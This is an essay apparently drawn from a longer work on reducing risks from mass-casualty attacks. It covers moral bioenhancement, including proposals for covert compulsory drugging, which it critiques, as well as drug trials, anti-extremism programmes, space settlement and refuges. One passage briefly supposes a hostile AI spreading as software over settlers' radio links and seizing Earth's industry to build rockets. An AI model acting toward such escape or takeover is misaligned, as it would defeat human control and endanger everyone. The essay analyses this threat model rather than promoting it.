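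The argument also conflates two problems. Weak concern for strangers helps explain why rich countries do too little about climate change, one of the dangers Persson and Savulescu have in mind, but not why somebody would release a pathogen. Nearly everyone has limited sympathy for strangers, yet almost nobody wants to kill them all. A treatment could make most people more generous without affecting the few who want to cause mass harm.

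### What halving the number of attackers would achieve

Bostrom doubts that changing motives would do much against a Type-1 vulnerability, even if it worked on many would-be attackers. Disaster follows if the number of people willing to attack is at least the number needed to devastate civilization. Nobody knows in advance how many would be needed, because that depends on a technology that hasn't been invented yet. One attacker might be enough with a pathogen, while a cheap nuclear bomb might require several hundred. Bostrom therefore suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so that the number needed is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

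If the possible values of T start at T₀ and cover k orders of magnitude, the chance of disaster is

(log₁₀ R − log₁₀ T₀) / k

as long as R falls within that range. Halving R takes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, off the top line, so the chance of disaster falls by

0.30 / k

This comes to 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 points if k is 6, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent. The table starts from 8,000 willing attackers.

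| Willing attackers | Chance of disaster if it takes between 1 and 1 million attackers (k = 6) | Chance if it takes between 10 and 10,000 (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 65% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 87% |
| 800 | 48% | 63% |
| 80 | 32% | 30% |
| 8 | 15% | 0% |

Even Persson and Savulescu's most ambitious suggestion would leave a large risk. Men commit roughly nine in ten murders worldwide. If would-be mass killers follow the same pattern, a treatment that made every man as peaceful as the average woman would reduce the number of willing attackers by 80%, to 1,600. The chance of disaster would still be 53% in the middle column and 73% in the last.

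A defender could answer that small changes in the average person can have large effects at the extremes. If willingness to kill followed a bell curve, with one person in a million beyond the danger point, shifting the whole curve by half a standard deviation would cut that group about thirteenfold, from 8,000 people worldwide to 600. This is the best argument for treating everybody, but it assumes that mass killers differ from ordinary people only in being less kind, and that the treatment works as well on them as on everyone else. The same curve may not describe people acting on a delusion or a doctrine.

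Bostrom's calculation also leaves out some benefits, because it counts only the devastation of civilization. If each attacker destroyed one city, halving the number of attackers would save half of those cities, whether or not civilization survived. If one attack came every five years on average, halving the number of attackers would also lengthen the average wait to ten years, which might be long enough to develop a defence. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that a slightly kinder public might be more willing to support stronger governance.

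Moral enhancement works much better while only a small, screened group has the technology, because halving each member's chance of causing mass harm then roughly halves the total risk. Consent is also easier, because a laboratory could make treatment a condition of working with the deadliest germs, and anyone who objected could take another job. Bostrom makes a similar point about wars between states, arguing that when only a few governments have a dangerous weapon, making even some of them more peaceful could help a great deal.

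### Compulsory, secret or voluntary

The people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to ask for it, so Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that any safe treatment should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water". Their later writing takes no firm position, as Rakić and Ćirković point out in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016). A compulsory programme would have to cover every country, and someone planning mass murder would have the strongest reason to avoid it. Forced treatment might also radicalize some citizens, as Ćirković thinks totalitarian regimes do.

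In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret, which would avoid resistance. Doctors might give it to children with their vaccines, or someone might add it to the water supply. Few people could escape it, and the government would not have to fine or imprison people for refusing. Nobody would suffer from knowing that the state had altered their character. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) argues unconditionally that the treatment should be both compulsory and secret.

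Crutchfield counts the absence of fines and prisons as a gain for liberty. But it is strange to call people freer because they don't know what someone has done to them. Another philosopher, Alexander Zambrano, objected that a secret programme would undermine autonomy more than an open one. Crutchfield disputes this in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Crutchfield concedes, however, that a secret programme would sacrifice transparency and that its discovery could destabilize society.

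Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that secrecy would be justified only if an open programme left a much greater risk than a covert one. Only 3% of people in the UK refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, and he thinks it would have been wrong to reach them by disguising it as a flu vaccine. He adds that people can object only to a programme they know about. His point about dissent is persuasive, but the vaccine comparison is less so, because if 3% of people refused moral enhancement, they might include most of the would-be attackers.

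The practical objections to secrecy are stronger. Any group that could secretly drug billions of people through their water could also poison them, so the programme would create the kind of power it was meant to guard against. Doctors would not know about the drug, so if one person in 10,000 had a serious reaction, 800,000 people would fall ill without their doctors being able to identify the cause. Crutchfield suggests that the staff might keep the secret better if they had taken the enhancer themselves, but people with a stronger conscience might instead feel obliged to reveal it.

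Rakić and Ćirković want moral bioenhancement to be voluntary. They describe three possible futures: extinction, a totalitarian order that prevents extinction, and a humanity that has chosen to become morally better. They think freedom is so essential to being human that taking it away would itself cause part of the harm people are trying to prevent. They would look for treatments that encourage long-term thinking and respect for other people's liberty.

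They don't propose any incentives for volunteers. Elsewhere, Rakić has argued that moral people tend to be happier, so people might volunteer out of self-interest. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, finds this unconvincing, given how many people were wary of a Covid-19 vaccine. Governments could instead pay volunteers or offer them tax cuts. That might attract many people, but probably not someone planning an attack they expect to die in.

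Gibson defends a voluntary programme by analogy with herd immunity. When enough people have been vaccinated, a disease can no longer spread, so those who refused the vaccine are safer too. Behaviour also spreads from person to person. Gibson cites a study which found that rudeness at work passed from one employee to another, and even to people who had never met the first. If enough people took a moral enhancer, cruelty might similarly stop spreading. Some killers imitate earlier ones, so this could lower p a little. But Gibson accepts that it would not directly stop a small group determined to cause mass harm, and that police would still have to deal with such groups.

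Relying on volunteers would reduce the risk only slightly if few would-be attackers took part. Suppose that 90% of the public volunteers but only 10% of 8,000 would-be attackers do, leaving 7,200. By Bostrom's method, the chance of disaster would fall by less than one percentage point if k is 6, and by 1.5 points if k is 3.

### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu also imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts, whether or not they consent, and can change those thoughts within nanoseconds without their noticing. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing a greater evil can justify it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say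 they do not expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to test whether the horror most people feel at the idea has a rational basis. They don't call it moral enhancement, because it would stop people from choosing evil without giving them better motives.

Harris thinks the machine would destroy morality. He argues that people need the "freedom to fall" because, in a line that Gibson quotes, "there is no virtue in doing what you must". Persson and Savulescu reply with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Someone who happily sits in a room without knowing that the door is locked stays freely, even though they couldn't have left. In the same way, they argue, a person who never considers murder acts for their own reasons and deserves full credit, because the machine never has to step in.

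That reply works for most people but not for those whose minds the machine changes. They lose only the freedom to commit atrocities, which the law already denies them. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Persson and Savulescu as saying that the absence of victims would outweigh this loss, and it is hard to disagree when the crime is killing millions.

Harris's objection is weaker still against a drug that strengthens sympathy. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* distinguishes treatments that improve people's motives from those that only block their actions. Someone with better motives can still choose to do wrong but is less inclined to. Persson and Savulescu add that people who always try to do what is right are no less free than people who sometimes fail. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) still questions whether anything can count as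 moral enhancement if it stops people from choosing for themselves to try to be good.

He has a better point when he asks who would regulate the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts it prevents. Some acts, such as killing innocent people without their consent, would always be forbidden. If members of the assembly were about to vote to allow them, the machine would change their minds too. Rakić and Ćirković think "police machine" would be a better name.

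This has the same flaw as Yudkowsky's Sysop, because nobody could correct a mistake in the permanent list. Someone would have to tell the machine who counts as innocent. It might stop an air force from bombing an aggressor's weapons factory because cleaners were inside, and the country under attack could then lose the war. Legislators who saw the problem and wanted to fix it would lose the desire to do so.

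### Who decides what is moral

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) objects that if people are too flawed to handle modern technology, they may also be too flawed to redesign human nature. A worldwide institution would have to run any moral enhancement programme under strict principles written by unenhanced people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* (2013) that governments and others would be more likely to use moral enhancement technology for ill than for good.

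Governments have used biological treatments to change people's behaviour before. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with another man, and he accepted a year of hormone treatment to suppress his sex drive instead of prison. Persson and Savulescu give hormonal castration of paedophiles as an example of a biological treatment that works better than education. Its purpose is far more defensible, because it protects children, but the officials who punished Turing also believed they were protecting public morals.

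Flawed people sometimes build institutions that behave better than they do. Judges have prejudices, for example, but appeals and public hearings catch some of their mistakes. An enhancement programme could start with volunteers and expand only if independent researchers found that it helped. These safeguards depend on openness and on people's freedom to refuse, so they would work much better for a voluntary programme than for a compulsory one, and they would not work at all for a secret one.

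People also disagree about what is moral. Supporters of enhancement can answer that nearly everyone condemns mass murder, so a programme need not settle arguments about abortion or taxes. But no known treatment reduces only the willingness to commit mass murder. Treatments act on broad traits like empathy, aggression and trust, and more of a good trait does not always lead to better behaviour. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of experiments that alter brain activity from outside the skull, warns that greater empathy might make people kinder to their own group but harsher towards outsiders who attack it.

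Some of the most dangerous people, like the radical environmentalists of RISE, may think of themselves as moral. Someone who wanted human extinction in order to end suffering might become more dangerous if they became more compassionate. Persson and Savulescu accept that sound judgement must guide sympathy, but judgement depends on beliefs, which are much harder than sympathy to change with a drug.

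### What the trials have found

Researchers have tested several drugs on moral behaviour, mostly in small experiments with healthy volunteers. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues studied oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, using a trust game. An investor could send up to 12 units of money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of the 58 investors, all male students, half took oxytocin as a nasal spray and half took a placebo. The median investor sent 10 units with oxytocin and 8 with the placebo. Oxytocin may have made the investors more trusting, but it did not make the strangers more trustworthy, as they returned no more money with it than without it.

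The result became famous, but later studies had mixed results. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, published a preregistered replication with 677 men. It had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as they expected. They found no effect in the condition that matched the original experiment. In a further analysis, they found tentative signs that oxytocin might increase trust in people who trust others very little, but only when the players had no contact at all, and they said this needed confirmation.

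Drugs that raise serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, have done somewhat better. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about 30 volunteers single doses of citalopram (an antidepressant), another drug and a placebo, each on a separate day. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. On citalopram, people were more likely to say it was wrong to push one man to his death to save five others. They were also less likely to punish someone who made them an unfair offer of money.

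Whether either change is an improvement depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian would usually save the five, and a society where nobody punishes unfairness might become less fair. The drug also had its strongest effects on people who were already high in empathy, but a programme against mass killers would need it to work best on people low in empathy.

In a larger experiment with 175 people, published in 2015, Crockett's team offered participants money in exchange for electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. People given a placebo would give up about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger, and those given citalopram about 73 pence. The citalopram group also gave up more to spare themselves, so the drug seems to have made them more averse to pain in general. The drug did change behaviour, but participants were choosing between small sums and mild harm, and none of them wanted to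 hurt anyone.

Psychedelic drugs have attracted interest more recently. In 2017 Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 32 volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and a placebo on different days. Psilocybin increased the volunteers' emotional empathy but did not change their decisions in moral dilemmas. Such trials are hard to interpret because people can usually tell when they have taken a psychedelic. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a 2025 plan for a review of the ethical arguments, notes that critics of moral bioenhancement doubt whether anyone can define moral improvement when people disagree about right and wrong. Psychedelics don't make people peaceful by themselves, since even the violent Aum Shinrikyo cult gave its followers LSD during initiation rites.

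None of these trials measured serious violence, and it would be very hard for any trial to do so. Suppose one untreated person in a thousand would commit a serious attack during a study, and a treatment halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group. If the rate were one in a million, they would need about 47 million in each. A government introducing a moral enhancer would therefore have to rely on results from games and questionnaires, without knowing whether the enhancer prevented mass murder.

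*Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* also describes a significant gap between the effects of such drugs and the claim that they make people more moral. It notes that it would be hard to show that long-term use of a drug with no medical benefit was safe enough to be justified.

### Ordinary ways of changing people

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking. Persson and Savulescu object that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Intelligence also did not stop Aum's scientists from joining a murderous cult, and better education gives people more skill as well as more wisdom. But Persson and Savulescu also mention Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people instead of 100 million if they had been as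 deadly as those of a typical tribal society. If that is even roughly right, laws, trade, schooling and other social changes have reduced violence far more than any drug has.

Some ordinary programmes have also done well in trials much larger than those of moral enhancers. Becoming a Man, a programme in Chicago, teaches teenage boys from poor neighbourhoods to think before they react. In two randomized trials with several thousand boys in total, Sara Heller and colleagues found that taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50% while the programme lasted. However, the programme mainly prevents impulsive violence, and someone who spends a year growing a pathogen is acting deliberately.

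Mental health care is closer to what Persson and Savulescu want, because it includes drugs that change behaviour. In a 2014 study of more than 80,000 Swedish patients who had taken antipsychotics or mood stabilizers, Seena Fazel and colleagues compared each patient's record during periods with and without the medicine. Violent crime was 45% lower while patients were taking antipsychotics. This was not a randomized trial, and patients may take their medicine more regularly when their lives are going better. Most people with a mental illness are never violent, but some would-be mass killers are delusional or suicidal, and treatment might stop a few of them. Treatment also helps the patients, so many will accept it voluntarily.

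Mental health care can fail if people fear the consequences of asking for it. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately crashed an airliner into the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. Doctors had judged him unfit to work, but he hid this from the airline, and the doctors did not report it. A pilot or laboratory worker who expects that admitting to suicidal thoughts would end their career has a strong reason to keep quiet. Employers could reduce that fear by offering confidential help and a way back to work, although they would still have to keep someone in crisis away from dangerous work.

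Programmes against violent extremism try to find people at risk and change their minds before they attack. In Britain, teachers, doctors and others can refer someone to a programme called Prevent, which may offer a mentor, counselling or help with housing. It received nearly 7,000 referrals in the year to March 2024. This is far less intrusive than giving a drug to all 68 million people in the country, and it focuses on people who have already worried somebody. But as with moral bioenhancement, it is hard to show that the programme prevents attacks, because almost nobody who is referred would have carried one out anyway.

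Prevent can also miss the people it is meant to identify. Between 2019 and 2021, schools referred a teenager named Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times because of his interest in violence, and officials closed the case each time. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and police later found that he had made ricin, a poison, at home. A government review concluded that staff had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology. Prevent could correct this by accepting people fixated on violence for its own sake, but it would then need counsellors for many more people.

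## Spreading humanity across separate settlements

Any programme to stop attackers will miss some of them, as Prevent missed Rudakubana. Dispersal is meant to limit D, the number of people killed, on the assumption that some attack will eventually succeed. It involves keeping part of humanity in separate settlements on other worlds or in refuges on Earth.

### The case for dispersal

The physicist Stephen Hawking suggested that humanity might face extinction if it did not settle space within a century, according to a 2018 Nautilus essay by Torres. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, wants to settle Mars for the same reason. SpaceX promises "species-level redundancy" in the documents for its 2026 share sale, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk’s wants to send a million people to Mars*. In engineering, redundancy means having a spare part that takes over when the main one fails.

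Ćirković, the astronomer who named the Ye Wenjie effect, gives a fuller defence in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that the Earth's biosphere is a single system, and so more fragile than several would be. He also values the variety that settlement would bring, and thinks history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Settlements with different laws could try different ways of preventing attacks and copy the ones that worked. Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer, suggests that colonies on Mars or in the asteroid belt might also restrain a tyrannical world government on Earth, which would otherwise have no outside opponents.

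Distance might make dangerous research safer too. Roy and The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* both propose putting it in isolated space laboratories that people could destroy if something escaped. This would help against accidents, but a scientist who wanted to cause a pandemic could still try to bring a sample home.

### Who would survive

Moving a small share of humanity to another planet guards against extinction but does almost nothing to protect the people attacked. If a million people lived on Mars and eight billion on Earth, an attack that killed everyone on Earth would leave only about one person in 8,000 alive.

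Moving enough people off Earth to change that is unrealistic. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so rockets would have to carry away about 190,000 people a day just to stop the number on Earth from rising.

The value of dispersal therefore depends on how much the survival of the species matters, separately from the number of deaths. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. People who agree with Parfit have a strong reason to pay for a settlement that saves one person in 8,000, but people who care mainly about those alive today have very little reason to do so.

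Critics of space settlement sometimes ask which humanity it would save. The question is reasonable for taxpayers who would pay for a settlement and then die in an attack on Earth, though *We the Living*, a defence of settlement, says there is a lot of confusion and hypocrisy behind it. Most feared attacks, including one that killed 15% of humanity (Bostrom's threshold for devastation), would also leave billions of survivors on Earth. A colony might help them rebuild, but humanity would not need it to survive.

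### The arithmetic of separation

Suppose there are n settlements, each with a probability q of being destroyed in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all of them in that century is q^n. With three settlements and q = 0.1, that is 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single settlement.

Now suppose there is also a probability c that one cause destroys every settlement at once. Either this happens, or it does not happen (probability 1 − c) and the settlements must all fail separately. The chance of losing everything becomes

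c + (1 − c)q^n

If c is 0.02, the risk with three settlements is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Settlements | Chance of losing all, independent causes only | With a 2% shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Adding a second settlement lowers the risk a great deal, but later ones lower it very little. Going from three settlements to six lowers it by about a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the risk from the shared cause lowers it by one percentage point.

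The most obvious shared cause is dependence on Earth. The blog SelfAwarePatterns (2019) predicts that any early colony would need vital supplies from Earth and would not last long if civilization there destroyed itself. If two colonies both depend on Earth in this way, the chance of losing all three equals the chance of losing Earth, so the colonies add no protection.

Some settlements would also be less safe than others. People on Mars would live in sealed buildings, where one person could kill many others by sabotaging the air supply, without a pathogen. If Earth has a 10% chance of destruction and each of two colonies has a 50% chance, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, assuming the risks are independent. Any shared cause would raise that figure.

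Dispersal also works badly if mass destruction becomes so easy that almost every settlement contains someone who will attempt it. If each settlement has a 90% chance of being destroyed (q = 0.9), the chance of losing all of three settlements is still 73%, and getting it below 1% would take 44 settlements. Dispersal therefore cannot replace measures that make attacks rarer.

Over longer periods, the risk of losing every settlement depends heavily on whether survivors can resettle the lost ones. If three settlements each have an independent 10% chance of being lost per century, the chance of losing all three within 1,000 years is about 28% without rebuilding. It falls to about 1% if survivors always replace a lost settlement before the next century begins. Adding a 2% chance per century of a single event that destroys all three would raise that 1% to about 19%.

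### What can cross space

Many disasters would be confined to Earth. Widespread attacks on Earth with cheap nuclear bombs would not directly harm anyone on Mars, and neither would an organism that ruined Earth's ecosystems.

Passengers could carry an infection to another settlement. The trip to Mars takes six to nine months, which is a good quarantine against a disease that kills within weeks but would not stop one that can stay hidden for years, such as HIV. An attacker could also hide a pathogen in cargo. Remoteness alone does not keep a disease out. In December 2020, Covid-19 infected 36 people linked to a Chilean base in Antarctica.

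Knowledge travels fastest, since a radio message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars (Crawford, 2022, *Brightening the Skies*). If someone on Earth published an easy way to cause mass destruction, everyone on Mars could read it the same day, and Mars might have its own apocalyptic residual of people willing to use it. A small colony that controlled its own supplies could at least lock up the ingredients sooner than Earth could.

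A hostile AI is probably the hardest threat to escape. According to The Space Review's article, even an advanced superintelligence might have difficulty crossing the vacuum between settlements. This seems optimistic, because an AI could travel as software over the settlers' own radio links, and they would rely on computers for air and water. They could cut the links, but they would have to notice the danger first. An AI that had taken over Earth's industry could also build its own rockets. Anyone who thinks AI is the main danger should therefore use a high value of c and expect little from dispersal.

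### Deudney's objection

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make humanity less safe. He supports asteroid defences and satellites that monitor arms agreements. But according to a summary by New Books Network, he thinks colonies would create new threats without reducing the old ones, and he wants humanity to give up trying to settle space.

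Deudney expects wars between worlds, because no common authority would govern them. He also expects space to be "extremely offense dominant" (quoted in Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*), meaning that attacking would be much easier than defending. Fear of attack could weaken arms treaties and push governments on Earth towards tyranny. The colonies might also become tyrannies, since a society that one saboteur could destroy has a strong reason to watch everybody.

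Roy also warns that more settlements would mean more teams developing new technology, some of it dangerous in ways that nobody can foresee. He accepts that even if Earth and most settlements agreed to forgo an enhancement technology, a single isolated settlement could pursue it. A country on Earth that refused to join such an agreement would pose the same problem, but inspectors would need months to reach the settlement.

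Deudney's most vivid example is that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth might be able to push another one onto it. The Space Review's article makes a good case that the second task is much harder. The Earth moves by its own width in about seven minutes, so delaying an asteroid by that long is enough to make it miss. Making an asteroid hit the Earth takes far greater precision, often years or decades of advance work, and an asteroid whose path crosses the Earth's at the right time. Astronomers would probably notice the change and have time to respond. Nuclear weapons are faster and easier to hide. The careers organization 80,000 Hours had warned about weaponized asteroid deflection, but revised its advice in December 2024 in response to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*.

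A small group would find an asteroid attack especially difficult, unless it already had the equipment. Roy worries about one deranged person controlling an asteroid or a starship, much as Lubitz controlled an airliner. He calls a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light a "planet killer", which is an exaggeration. A 100-tonne craft at that speed would carry the energy of about 11,000 megatons of TNT, more than 200 times the largest bomb ever tested but only about a ten-thousandth of the impact that killed off the dinosaurs. It could still devastate a large region, but nobody is close to building such a craft.

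Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees with Deudney that ungoverned expansion would be dangerous. He proposes a federation that every new settlement would join from the start, as new American states joined an existing union. Distance would not prevent this within the Solar System, because a message reaches Pluto in about five hours, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

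Crawford expects this federation to grow out of a world government, which he thinks humanity needs anyway, though it faces formidable political obstacles. Deudney doubts that people who have failed to overcome anarchy on Earth will manage it in space. Deudney has the stronger position for now, because the colonies might well come before the world government. Crawford also treats the American Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people, as an exception in the history of federations, but one such war might be catastrophic if fought with the weapons Deudney has in mind. A federation strong enough to police every settlement would also create a new risk to all of them, because whoever captured it could harm them all.

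### Torres and Ćirković

Torres took up Deudney's theme before *Dark Skies* appeared and extended it to settlements around other stars. Torres argued in *Nautilus* that people on different worlds would evolve differently, alter their own bodies and minds, and develop separate languages and religions, until they could no longer understand each other's intentions. Each group would then arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see those weapons as a threat. This is the "security dilemma", in which even peaceful neighbours can frighten each other into war.

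On Earth, a government can break this cycle by protecting everyone, but Torres thinks no government could do so between stars. Gliese 581 d, which Torres treats as a nearby planet, is about 20 light years away, so a call for help would take 20 years to arrive and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80. Deterrence would fail too, because a world might not be able to tell which of many civilizations had attacked it. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an aggressor eventually appears among many independent powers.

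Torres imagines a suicidal cult using a particle accelerator to start a chain reaction that destroys the universe at the speed of light. Dispersal would not protect against that, but the physics is speculative. Torres concludes that humanity should delay colonization, and "the longer the delay, the better", as quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

Ćirković calls interstellar war close to a contradiction in terms. An invading force would have to cross an enormous distance without supplies, while the defenders would know their own system and could concentrate their forces. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. The invaders could also find the same resources at billions of undefended stars. Ćirković also considers weapons that destroy galaxies. He calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would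 require the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and would take at least ten million years.

These points are good reasons to doubt that one civilization would attack another for plunder, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would attack out of fear. A civilization that strikes first out of fear does not need to bring anything home, so it could send a missile instead of an army. Ćirković expects future beings to leave behind the aggression that humans inherited from evolution, but the security dilemma can arise even among unaggressive people if they cannot be sure about each other. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* answers the problem of fear better by arguing that isolated worlds that share no resources have little reason to think about each other at all.

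Ćirković is most convincing when he separates the Solar System from the galaxy. Torres's obstacles to government come from communication delays of decades or more, while a settlement on Mars would face delays of minutes. Because they are closer together, settlements within the Solar System would be much easier to govern than settlements around different stars, but also much easier to attack.

Ćirković's other main reply concerns freedom. People on Earth will also alter their bodies and minds and develop new ways of life, and they will be much closer to their enemies. If diversity leads to war, he argues, then a government would have to suppress it on Earth too, by force if necessary. He finds this conclusion repugnant.

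Torres thinks that diverse people can live in peace under a common government, and that such a government is possible on Earth but not across the galaxy. Torres could therefore oppose space colonization and still allow people on Earth to be as different as they like. But to enforce a ban on colonization, some authority would have to control every large rocket for centuries and stop anyone from leaving secretly, which would bring back the dangers of permanent surveillance.

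### How soon a settlement could survive alone

SpaceX's Starship, the rocket Musk intends to use, reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026. The company cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). SpaceX still has to show that it can move fuel between Starships in space, which a trip to Mars requires. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* describes repeated delays to that test.

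Musk's dates have also slipped. He once planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. In February 2026, he said SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take "20+ years" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026)). In December, he hoped to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars in five to six years (Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026)).

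A settlement offers protection only once it can survive without Earth, so landing people is a small part of the task. Estimates of how many people survival would take differ enormously because they measure different things. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work needed to survive on another planet with the hours settlers could provide. A larger group can share a greenhouse or a workshop, so each person has less to do, and he found that 110 people might be enough. The anthropologist Cameron Smith studied the genetic health of a population on a long space voyage, and in 2014 recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining today's technology takes at least 100 million people.

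On Mars, industry is probably a tighter limit than genetics. Settlers would need electronics to run their life support, and the most advanced machines for printing computer chips have about 100,000 parts, from thousands of suppliers. Settlers could use simpler chips and store spares, but if they couldn't make more, ten years of spares would keep the colony alive for only ten more years.

Musk aims to settle a million people on Mars. SpaceX's board will grant him a billion shares if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent Martian colony of that size, according to Fortune (2026). The figure is a condition of his pay, not an estimate of what a colony needs. Dawn's *SpaceX to give out bonus when 1m humans settle on Mars* reports that most experts think a million people on Mars is at least decades away. Good opportunities to fly there come about every 26 months. To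 move a million people in 20 years, with 100 on each ship, SpaceX would have to send more than 1,000 ships at every opportunity, and many more for cargo.

A self-sufficient Mars colony is therefore unlikely to exist before the second half of this century, and may take much longer. Mirror bacteria might exist before then, and AI models are already helping beginners with biology, so a colony may come too late for the first of these dangers. Natural disasters give little reason to hurry. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact ending humanity is one in 100 million per year, or one in a million over a century.

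### Refuges on Earth

A refuge on Earth could provide some of the same protection much sooner. Researchers led by Seth Baum have studied isolated refuges where people could outlast a global catastrophe and then rebuild. Ćirković accepts that refuges and food stores could help humanity survive longer on Earth, though he thinks many such measures could be carried out more efficiently in space.

Housing people on Mars would probably cost more than housing them in a refuge on Earth. SpaceX has cut the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit from about $54,000 in the shuttle era to around $1,500, according to Noema's *The Mars Delusion*. At that price, putting a tonne of food into orbit still costs $1.5 million, and sending it on to Mars would cost more. A refuge in Iceland could receive the same tonne by ship, and its residents would have air to breathe. Even after almost any attack, Earth would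 remain far easier to live on than Mars.

Isolation has worked against a pandemic before. In November 1918, a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as refuges from a pandemic severe enough to threaten humanity, and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. These countries could protect millions of people if they closed their borders in time. Any planned colony is at least decades away from being able to protect that many.

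A refuge is difficult to close in time. An engineered virus might spread silently for two months before anyone noticed it, and by then travellers would have carried it to every country with an airport. A small refuge could avoid this by staying closed except when it changes residents. If three refuges each changed residents once a year, with the changes four months apart, a virus that spread unnoticed for two months could coincide with only one change, so at least two refuges would remain sealed. Newcomers could also spend three months in quarantine before entering.

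Refuges on Earth share more causes of failure than settlements on different planets do. If mirror bacteria were as dangerous as some scientists fear, they might still be widespread in the soil and sea when the residents came out. A hostile AI or a determined government could find the refuges easily. Purpose-built refuges might also add little protection. Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2015 that government bunkers, submarines at sea and isolated peoples already provide some of it. But most bunkers and submarines hold only months of supplies, and their occupants are mostly officials and sailors. To make them better refuges, governments could start by adding seeds, tools, medical supplies and people who know how to farm.

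## Building defences that everyone can use

Defences such as vaccines, air filters and secure software protect people where they already live, whereas refuges can save only the few people inside them. These defences lower s, the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and D, the number of people a successful attack kills. If ordinary people and institutions have these defences, nobody needs the power to watch everyone or to decide who may use a technology.

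### The case against a central protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it "d/acc". The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. According to the news site Unchained, he objected to plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely.

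In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that freedom depends on defence being easy. Where people cannot protect themselves, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest. He also thinks central authorities are often a source of danger. His example is Covid-19, which he says may have come from government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognize as airborne. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but the delay is well documented.

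*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) points out that civilization already contains powers far more capable than any one person, such as states and corporations, and survives because these have different aims and check one another. The framers of the US Constitution tried above all to prevent tyranny, and the paper proposes designing for AI in the same spirit, with many people owning many systems and none able to dominate the rest.

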